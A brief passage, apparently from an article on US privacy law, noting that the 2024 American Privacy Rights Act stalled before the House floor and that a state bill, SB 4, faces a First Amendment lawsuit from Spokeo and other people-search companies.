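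General privacy law is also at some risk. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 federal bill, would have replaced most state privacy laws, but it never reached the House floor. The more immediate danger to SB 4 is the First Amendment lawsuit by Spokeo and other people-search companies.
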